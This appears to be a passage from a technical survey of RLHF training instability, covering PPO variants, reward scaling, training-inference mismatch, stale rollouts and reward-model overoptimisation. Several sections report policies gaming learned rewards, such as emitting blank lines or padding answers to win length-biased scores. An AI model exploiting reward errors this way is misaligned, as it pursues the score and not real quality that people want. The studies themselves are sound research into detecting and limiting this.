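The resulting combination is called PPO-max. It also limits the size of each gradient, clips the critic's loss, keeps only a small store of past rollouts and mixes in ordinary pretraining text, as InstructGPT did. The KL penalty mattered most for long runs. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that the penalty had little effect, but it used a weight of 0.001 rather than PPO-max's 0.05, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

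PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, annotators preferred its answers 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. These comparisons show that the whole method improved on supervised fine-tuning, but not how much of the gain came from the stabilising changes. Zheng and colleagues cautioned that they had aimed for stability more than final quality, and that the reward score couldn't predict quality during training.

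Other researchers tried to rebuild OpenAI's original results. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) tried to match the learning curves of the 2019 code used by Ziegler and colleagues. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rebuilt the Reddit summarisation pipeline of Stiennon and colleagues from scratch and listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered. With those details in place, larger models gave better responses, and the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

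An independent team reproduced both the method and its scaling, which is good evidence that PPO isn't inherently erratic, at least for summaries. But this open reproduction of a 2020 result didn't come until 2024, and the objective above specifies hardly any of those 20-odd choices.

### Rewards without a fixed scale

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, and their spread can be wide or narrow depending on the data and on how long training lasts. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, used the same recipe to train 15 pairings of a small model with a text collection. Before RL, the average reward ranged from −8.5 to +6.6 across the pairings, and the standard deviation ranged from 1.1 to 4.1.

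The zero point matters mostly at the start. If rewards average −8.5 and a new critic predicts values near zero, every response has a large negative advantage, including the good ones. The spread matters throughout, because it sets the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Dividing the reward by $\sigma$ gives

$$\frac{r}{\sigma} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(r - \sigma\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big),$$

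so dividing scores by 4 favours the same policy as multiplying $\beta$ by 4. A value of $\beta$ that works with one reward model can therefore be far too weak with another.

In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise Icelandic supreme court rulings. The reward model overfitted so easily that they trained it for a single pass at a low learning rate. The first PPO runs were highly unstable. The policy learned to write blank lines, random characters and incomplete word endings, which the reward model scored too highly, and the KL divergence jumped.

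They then normalised the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training. The runs became much steadier, but learning was slow even over 20 epochs. Harðarson and colleagues blame PPO's conservative updates. The algebra above suggests another cause. If the raw scores had a standard deviation well above 1, normalising them would have had the same effect as a larger KL penalty. Normalisation would not have corrected the reward model, which would still rank a page of blank lines too highly.

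The policy's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 0.283 before RL to 0.269 after it. But a lawyer who ranked the output of five models on 25 rulings put the RL-trained policy first, with an average rank of 2.20 against 2.36 for the same model without RL. With one main evaluator and 25 rulings, a gap that small could be chance.

### One score for hundreds of tokens

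A 300-token answer may be good except for one false sentence. If the reward model marks it down for that sentence, the low score also counts against the other 280 or so tokens. Given enough samples, the useful tokens will also appear in better answers, and their probabilities will recover. In any one batch, though, their probabilities change for reasons unrelated to their quality.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces three effects to the use of a single final reward for a whole response. When the critic is inaccurate, the final reward dominates the advantages, so an update raises or lowers the probabilities of most tokens in a response together. Advantage estimates for early tokens are also noisier, because they depend on everything sampled afterwards. Finally, longer responses produce larger gradients, because more tokens receive the same signal. This analysis assumes that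 the final reward reaches every token almost undiminished, which corresponds to GAE with $\lambda$ near 1. With a lower $\lambda$, the advantages of early tokens depend more on the critic and less on the final reward.

Chen and colleagues argue that giving each token its own share of the reward, an obvious remedy, can make the problem worse, because people judge whole answers and a noisy score doesn't contain reliable information about single words. Their method first divides the reward among sentences. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the reward and the sentence's internal representation change. A regression on those changes estimates which direction of meaning affects the reward. A rule from bargaining theory then divides the total so that no single sentence gets nearly all of it. Finally, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens,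 within fixed bounds.

They tested this on Gemma-2-9B, training low-rank adapters with a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and repeated the runs with three random seeds. One of their measures of instability is the average change in the PPO objective between logged points:

| Method | Objective change, steps 0–1,000 | Objective change, steps 5,000–6,000 | KL divergence, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
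| One reward per response | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

The improvement is elevenfold early on but only about a third later. The reported spreads are larger than the averages in every objective column (for example, ±0.034 for ordinary PPO early on), so the differences are suggestive at best. The full method also drifted further from the reference model than ordinary PPO did.

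The warning about single tokens has better support. In an illustrative run at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, about three times the normal setting, training reward fell below zero for two existing methods that spread the reward over tokens. It stayed there for much of the run while the KL divergence kept rising. The sentence-based method avoided this. But ordinary PPO, which it is supposed to stabilise, also kept the KL divergence tightly controlled in the tests at higher learning rates.

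When a larger reward model judged answer quality, the new method beat ordinary PPO by 51.1% to 39.5%. It beat SCAR, one of the token-level methods, by only 45.8% to 44.1%, and lost to it on one of four other datasets. Chen and colleagues got similar wins over ordinary PPO with two smaller policies, judged by GPT-4o-mini, but their detailed stability figures cover only the 9-billion-parameter model. The sentence replacements add computation, and dividing the reward does not correct a reward that was wrong to begin with.

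### Using the same samples again

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to make many updates from each batch. Each extra pass moves the policy further from the one that generated the rollouts, and more tokens reach the flat part of the clipped objective, where they no longer contribute a gradient.

Çağatan and colleagues replace the flat part with a slope that leads back. Their method, clipping-free policy optimisation (CFPO), adapts an objective from earlier work on simulated environments:

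$$\rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2.$$

For an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the slopes compare as follows:

| Ratio | Slope with clipping | Slope with CFPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | Drops to 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | −1 |

Both objectives stop rewarding an increase in the ratio once it reaches 1.2. CFPO gradually slows the policy as the ratio approaches that point and pulls the ratio back if it goes higher.

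A comparison of CFPO with a clipped baseline, GRPO, covered 80 training runs on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses in place of a critic. One set of runs varied the number of passes over each batch from 1 to 16. Among models without prior instruction tuning, GRPO collapsed at 8 passes for the two smaller sizes and at 16 for the largest. CFPO tolerated more passes at the two smaller sizes, breaking down at 16 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and staying stable for the 3-billion-parameter model, but it brought no gain for the largest, where it also broke down at 16. On models that already followed instructions, CFPO remained stable throughout.

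Stability also depends on how the data is reused. Splitting a fresh batch into as many as eight successive updates didn't cause collapse by itself, but making around eight passes over the same data did. Four passes were safe alone but could fail when the batch was also split into more updates.

These runs had no KL penalty by default, so clipping or its replacement was the main restraint on the policy. They are therefore a severe test, but less like ordinary RLHF. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had found reusing old samples less destabilising. They computed the ratio against the frozen reference model throughout, which they likened to having an infinitely large store of old samples, and saw only some fluctuation late in training. Adding a KL penalty made training even steadier but the final policy worse.

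Çağatan and colleagues also ran RLHF with a learned reward model on Llama-3-8B, again without a critic. Under the clipped objective, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With CFPO their length stayed stable:

| Measure | Before RL | Clipped objective | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
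| Average of six standard tests | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

The raw win rates are close, but adjusting for length removes much of the clipped policy's gain. CFPO also preserved more of the original model's abilities. But it did worse than GRPO on one set of school mathematics problems for two of the three model sizes, apparently because its policies at those sizes more often left answers incomplete or switched language. CFPO has not been tested with PPO's critic or on models above 8 billion parameters, and Çağatan and colleagues say it could be too restrictive for larger models.

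### Starting points and software faults

When Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, RL damaged the model's language. Haque and colleagues propose a threshold for how good the starting model has to be. In their 15 combinations, with models of 70 million to 410 million parameters, every reward gain above 0.2 came from a supervised model with a perplexity below 20. But three of the eight combinations with a perplexity below 20 gained nothing, all of them on news articles. Fluency seems to be necessary but not sufficient at this size, which is consistent with their other condition, that the reward model must be able to distinguish good text from bad.

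Some reported faults look like properties of PPO but come from the software. In some versions of a common library, the adapters loaded for RL were frozen without warning, so the policy never changed even though it generated responses and the code computed a loss. The run would look stable if judged only by its KL divergence.

Another fault concerned bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with little precision. PPO computes its ratio by subtracting two log-probabilities that are nearly equal, so rounding can swamp the difference. Haque and colleagues report ratios above a million during the first steps in models with fewer than 200 million parameters, and they switched all PPO calculations to 32 bits. Rounding the final log-probabilities seems too small a cause, though. Near −5, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart, which would distort a ratio by a few per cent, whereas a ratio of a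 million needs a difference of 13.8. Errors from earlier in the calculation, or some other fault, must have contributed. Their formula also compares the policy with the supervised model instead of the policy that wrote the rollouts, so the figure may not carry over to standard PPO. (Small differences between the programs that generate text and those that train on it can distort the ratio too.)

To prevent collapse caused by bad rewards, they normalised the rewards and clipped them at three standard deviations. Their code skips any mini-batch whose average ratio exceeds 5, and it restores the last saved weights if a parameter becomes infinite or undefined. All 15 runs then finished without collapsing, but only three showed statistically significant reward gains. One got significantly worse, and the other eleven showed no clear change.

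Haque and colleagues trained for only 250 steps, on artificial preference pairs made by cutting off, shuffling or mismatching text. They tested the effect of their fixes on just one model, with 70 million parameters. Without the fixes, either its reward didn't change or the run crashed in the first mini-batch. With all of them, it completed training, but its average reward was slightly lower than before.

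## Why can faster generation make training collapse?

Generation takes half or more of the time in most RL steps, so large systems speed it up in two ways. They generate responses with a separate engine built for generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients in a training framework. Many also start generating the next batch while the policy is still training on the last one.

Both shortcuts make the data off-policy, which violates the policy gradient's assumption that responses come from exactly the policy it updates. With a separate engine, the generation and training programs compute different probabilities from the same weights (training-inference mismatch). With overlapping generation, the responses come from out-of-date weights (staleness).

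### Same weights, different probabilities

Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. The bfloat16 format can't represent any number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding 1 again gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPU programs usually keep their running totals at higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller, but the remaining errors pass through dozens of layers.

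The generation engine produces a response one token at a time, while the trainer processes all the response's tokens together. Each also has its own kernels, the small programs that run single operations on a GPU. Even the same kernel can give different results for the same input, because it may divide up the work differently when the batch size changes.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B on a competition mathematics problem. After the words "The problem states", the generation engine's most likely next token was "that". The trainer, with identical weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. Most other tokens in the sentence matched closely. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability between the generation engine and the trainer stayed small,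 but the largest gaps were near 1, meaning the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

Mixture-of-experts models have much larger gaps. Each of their layers contains many sub-networks (experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a rounding error can change which one runs, which changes everything computed afterwards.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, with an ordinary (dense) 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. At 6,000 positions in each model's responses, they compared the log-probabilities that the two engines gave to the likeliest next tokens:

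| Model and position | Gaps above 0.5 | Gaps above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in every layer | 4.51% | 0.47% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in at least one layer | 10.35% | 1.62% |

The two engines picked different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers, and they matched in every layer at only 8% of positions. Even where the experts match, the gaps are far larger than in the dense model, so routing at the current position can't fully explain them. Yu and colleagues suggest that different routing earlier in the response may still have an effect.

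### What a mismatched token does to the gradient

Write $\mu$ for the generation engine's probabilities and $\pi$ for the trainer's. Importance sampling corrects for data from the wrong distribution by giving each sample a weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[g(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, g(y)\right].$$

Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the trainer gives it 0.01. The weight is 0.01/0.4 = 1/40. The engine produces this token 40 times as often as the trainer's policy would, so without the weight, the token contributes 40 times too much to the average gradient. If it appears in responses with positive advantages, training strongly promotes a token that is unlikely under the trainer's policy.

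The opposite case is rarer but harder to handle. If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.4, the correct weight is 40. This weight keeps the average over many batches correct, but the token can outweigh nearly everything else in the batch where it appears.

PPO's own ratio doesn't solve this. In many systems, the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, so the ratio for the first token above starts at 0.01/0.01 = 1 and doesn't show the mismatch. Other systems use the probabilities that the engine recorded, so the ratio starts at 0.025. The gradient then gets the correct small weight if the advantage is positive, but the token has no gradient if the advantage is negative, because the ratio is already below the clipping limit of 0.8.

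The errors can build up more in longer responses. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for rewards of 0 or 1, the error in the expected gradient is at most a constant times the square of the response length. Each token adds its own error and also makes the text that follows less typical of the trainer's policy. The bound for 3,000 tokens is 100 times the bound for 300, though the actual error can be much smaller.

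### Cause or symptom?

Three diagnoses from 2026 lead to different remedies for mismatch. All three come from RL with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a reward model checks the answers to mathematics problems.

The most direct test removes the mismatch and changes nothing else. To do this, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a generation engine that shares the trainer's model code and kernels and always adds numbers in the same order, so its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. The first comparison trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with REINFORCE, which applies the plain policy gradient once per batch, without clipping. Validation used problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

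| Generation engine | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before decline at step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Mismatch alone can therefore make a run collapse. The result also held for a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, so collapse doesn't require expert routing. With GRPO on that model, the VeXact run kept a training reward of about 0.93. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. When it used the engine's recorded probabilities instead, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds and a small Llama model.

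In the run with recomputed probabilities, estimates of the KL divergence between the current and old policies, the usual warning sign, stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. The trainer computed both sets of probabilities, so the comparison did not include the engine's probabilities.

Using recorded probabilities corrects the ratio, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the policy, so an update that improves that version may not improve the engine's. In a short test on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantages after an update, compared with none when using VeXact.

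Zhang and colleagues argue that mismatch is an optimisation problem, because it grows during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch and no KL penalty. The run collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. The gradient also grew, although it should shrink as a model fits its data, which suggests that a growing share of it was noise. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch low.

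They argue that a lower learning rate helps because progress per step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noise grows with its square. A learning rate one-tenth as large makes progress one-tenth as fast but cuts the noise damage per step to one-hundredth. Using the low rate from the start would slow progress early on, when training is still stable, so they lower it in stages. They base the timing on a jump in average response length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which came at around step 100, well before the collapse. They multiply the step number of the jump by 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps have passed, down to a tenth of its starting value.

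For the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse, but halving every 250 only delayed it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 90, and halving every 160 steps worked best. The factor of 1.8 is based on two models from one family, trained on the same problems.

The two results are compatible, because VeXact removes the numerical difference and a lower learning rate stops training from amplifying it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a run in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, collapsed in much the same way. Better precision wasn't enough in that run, but FP16 only reduces the mismatch, so the run can't show what would happen with no mismatch. Raising the learning rate in a run with VeXact, to see whether it still collapsed, would be a more informative test.

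Yu and colleagues separate the gap between the engines from its effect on the weight. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log-odds between the engines, the weight is exactly

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If the gap $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight $k$ of 1.9, while one with a probability of 0.99 gets 1.01. In the reported measurements, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by less than a factor of two between confident and uncertain tokens, while that of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 300,000. Large weights therefore often reflect uncertainty about the next token, and a correction based only on the weight will act mostly on uncertain tokens.

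### Corrections and what they cost

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by its weight, up to a cap. With a cap of 2, the token with a weight of 0.025 keeps that weight, while the token with a weight of 40 has it reduced to 2. The cap limits the noise but introduces bias, because it underweights tokens that the engine produces too rarely.

Exact weights avoid this bias but can be extremely noisy. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that 99.96% of the variance in the weights came from tokens with weights above 1. Their own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), therefore caps only the high side, at $1 + 2.3(1-p)$. The cap is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.023 for one with 0.99. (For probabilities above 0.995 the cap stops tightening, since it would otherwise act on rounding errors in the stored values.)

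Filtering removes suspicious data. IcePop drops single tokens whose weights fall outside a fixed range, and other methods drop whole responses. One reason to consider whole responses is that token weights correct the choice of each token but not the chance of reaching that point in the text. The exact correction for a response is the product of its token weights, which quickly becomes unusable. For example, a 1% gap in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens produces a weight of about 21,000.

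Dropping responses discards data, especially from long responses. Suppose a rule rejects any response that contains a token with a large gap, and one token in 1,000 has such a gap. About 74% of 300-token responses survive, but about 5% of 3,000-token responses do. The policy then learns mostly from short answers, whatever their quality.

Yu and colleagues compared these methods on three mixture-of-experts models, which they trained on school mathematics problems with three random seeds each. The scores are average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

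| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact weights | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Truncated weights, cap of 2 | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Dropping tokens (IcePop) | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Dropping responses | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

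CIS had the highest average each time, but it led the next-best method by under 0.8 points, and a single method's average typically varied by 0.2 to 1.2 points between seeds. The uncorrected runs also improved on the starting models, so the comparison tests final accuracy, not whether correction prevents collapse.

A badly chosen correction can do far more harm than using none. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 cut the first model's average to 8.88, and raising the smallest weights to at least one-half cut it to 6.01. It isn't clear why the second change did so much harm, since using no correction raises those same weights to 1 without doing such damage.

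In the collapsing run that Zhang and colleagues studied, token weights with a cap of 2 prevented collapse. Most other importance-weight corrections delayed it, but the eventual collapse was more complete than with no correction. In the VeXact experiments, capping token weights and also dropping responses with a large total mismatch came close to matching the zero-mismatch run. But the researchers needed that run to tell which settings worked, and most teams don't have one.

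Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. One is to use FP16, which spaces numbers eight times more finely than bfloat16 over the range that both cover. However, its range is much smaller, so very large values overflow and very small gradients become zero. Earlier work reported steadier training with FP16, but Yu and colleagues found little gain on mixture-of-experts models. Using identical kernels for generation and training removes the mismatch entirely, but it is slower because these kernels can't rearrange the work to suit each batch.

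Routing replay records which experts the generation engine used and makes the trainer use the same ones. For the model with 24 layers and four selected experts per layer, this means storing 96 choices per token, or 288,000 for a response of 3,000 tokens. Replay does not remove ordinary rounding errors. If the trainer updates the policy several times on one batch, it may also have to use experts that the updated router would no longer choose.

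### What applies to learned rewards

The engines produce different probabilities before anything scores the response, so the mismatch and the formulas for correcting it are the same with a reward model. The point at which a run collapses is less likely to carry over from mathematics to ordinary RLHF. RLHF answers are often a few hundred tokens long, which leaves less room for errors to accumulate, and most runs have a KL penalty that limits how far the policy moves. But a collapse is harder to spot in RLHF, because a reward model may keep giving high scores to damaged text, while in mathematics the reward falls when the answers become wrong.

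Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of staleness directly with learned rewards in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They had the policy generate several mini-batches at once and then train on them in turn, so the later ones came from an increasingly outdated policy. On Reddit summaries, PPO did best with fresh responses and got worse as the number of mini-batches rose, with no sharp limit to the staleness it tolerated.

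Of the algorithms tested, an online form of direct preference optimisation was the most robust to stale data. It generates pairs of responses, uses a reward model to pick the better one and trains the policy on that choice. Larger policies were also less affected by stale data than smaller ones. In a practical test, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained asynchronously with this method about 40% faster than the synchronous version and reached the same final quality. This is good evidence that RLHF can work with mildly stale data, at least with a suitable algorithm.

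*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* also tests preference tuning, among other tasks. It replaces the usual policy gradient with an objective designed for off-policy data, and reports speed-ups of at least four times and better results than strong baselines such as online direct preference optimisation. The models ranged from 410 million to 7 billion parameters.

### How old can the data be?

Stale responses cause trouble through the same importance weights. As the policy moves away from the version that wrote them, a few responses acquire very large weights. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

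$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 64 responses all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size (ESS) is 64. If one of them has a weight of 40 instead, the ESS falls to 6.4, so the update is about as noisy as one based on six responses.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a falling ESS reliably predicted noisier gradients on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Their method lowers the learning rate when the ESS falls and chooses the baseline that minimises variance for off-policy data. They report stable training on responses up to 128 steps old. The drawback is that the model learns more slowly from the most outdated batches.

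GRPO makes staleness worse because it compares responses within a group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no response in a group can contribute to an update until the slowest one is complete, and the finished ones become staler in the meantime.

Old data doesn't always hurt training, though. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation, and needed fewer samples because it could reuse them. How stale the data can be therefore depends heavily on the training objective.

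Methods that work against staleness may still fail against mismatch. The VeXact paper cites a 2026 result that PPO's clipping helps with staleness but not mismatch. Clipping responds to how far the policy has changed since it generated the data, and mismatch is present even when the policy hasn't changed.

Generation and training can also overlap without using stale data. In *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), the trainer works on finished responses while the generation engine completes others from the same version of the policy. This saves less time than full asynchrony because the next batch has to wait for the new weights. The two engines can still compute different probabilities from the same weights, so the mismatch remains.

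## Why does the reward score rise while the answers get worse?

RL can make answers worse even with exact gradients and fresh responses, because it maximises the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people prefer. The estimate is most reliable for responses like those in the comparison data. A response can score highly because it is good or because the estimate is too high, and maximising the score favours both kinds of response.

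Suppose the score $s$ is a response's true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then responses with a given score have an average quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If quality and error vary equally, a response with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1, so half of the apparent gain is error. But expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error can't explain why answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, attribute the decline mainly to errors that grow as responses move away from the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparison data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy then keeps adding text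 after the extra length has stopped helping.

They also give an example of a search that goes wrong. A language model wrote thousands of answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small reward model with 12 million parameters (the proxy) picked the one it scored highest. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (the gold model) then scored that answer.

| Answers to choose from | Proxy's favourite | Proxy score | Gold score |
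|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores the right answer highest among ten answers, but among a hundred it gives a wrong answer a far higher score. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall described below appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole above the sponge.

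### How much of the gain is length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model was prompted to write both the better and the worse replies.

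Researchers grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
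| Win rate over supervised model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% is rough, because few bins on WebGPT contained many answers from both before and after PPO. The share was 15% with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the lengths closer together. Stack's share may be higher because its answers had nearly reached a length limit before RL.

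The length-only reward depended only on how close an answer was to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. Yet the policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on learned rewards. The judges in these comparisons were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and still had a higher win rate than the longest-of-eight answers, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, its answers were longer but its win rate fell to 53%.

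So the longer answers may really have been somewhat better. The more worrying result is that learned reward models added so little beyond length.

The preference data favour length only slightly. Always choosing the longer response matches 56% of the WebGPT labels, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among eight responses to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the examples the reward model learned most easily. The model had low confidence on most pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

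They then tried to fix the length bias at both stages. Changes to PPO, such as normalising rewards or dropping long rollouts, reduced the extra length but never removed it, and always lowered the reward. On WebGPT, normalising rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges preferred these shorter answers to ordinary PPO's 49% of the time. The extra hundred tokens had therefore raised the reward but hardly affected the judges' preferences.

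Balancing the preference data by length had mixed results. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Tracking real quality throughout a run would require buying new human labels at every stage. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They held out 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and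 gold scores.

They used PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and also best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 responses costs 5.9 nats and choosing from 60,000 costs 10. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

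Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ means faster early gains, and a larger $\beta$ means that the reward model's errors cancel them sooner. (This $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not the weight of the KL penalty, called $\lambda$ below.)

To see the shape of the RL curve, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which are convenient values and not fitted ones. The slope is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1 = 3$, so the gold reward peaks at $d = e^3 \approx 20$:

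| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 nats | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 nats | 4.2 |
| 20 | 400 nats | 5.0 |
| 30 | 900 nats | 4.5 |
| 40 | 1,600 nats | 3.1 |
| 55 | 3,025 nats | −0.1 |

All of the improvement is gone by the time $d$ reaches about 55. The proxy score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$ once training is well under way.

With the same values, best-of-n would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 responses, with a gold reward of 1. The fitted values differ between the methods, but the experiments also showed that PPO uses far more KL for the same improvement. PPO updates the policy repeatedly, each time starting from the previous version, while best-of-n only chooses among responses from the original model, so a KL of 10 nats is heavy optimisation for best-of-n but can be light for PPO. At equal proxy scores, the two methods look much more alike, though PPO's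 gold reward peaks higher.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. The RL formula also extrapolated to higher KL, but it can't be correct near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while for RL $\alpha$ stayed almost constant. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the example, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.2 more than doubles the highest gold reward, from 5.0 to 10.9. More labels also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons brought a large gain, but going over 2,000 comparisons four times brought none. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and improved less, but its gold reward peaked at almost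 the same KL.

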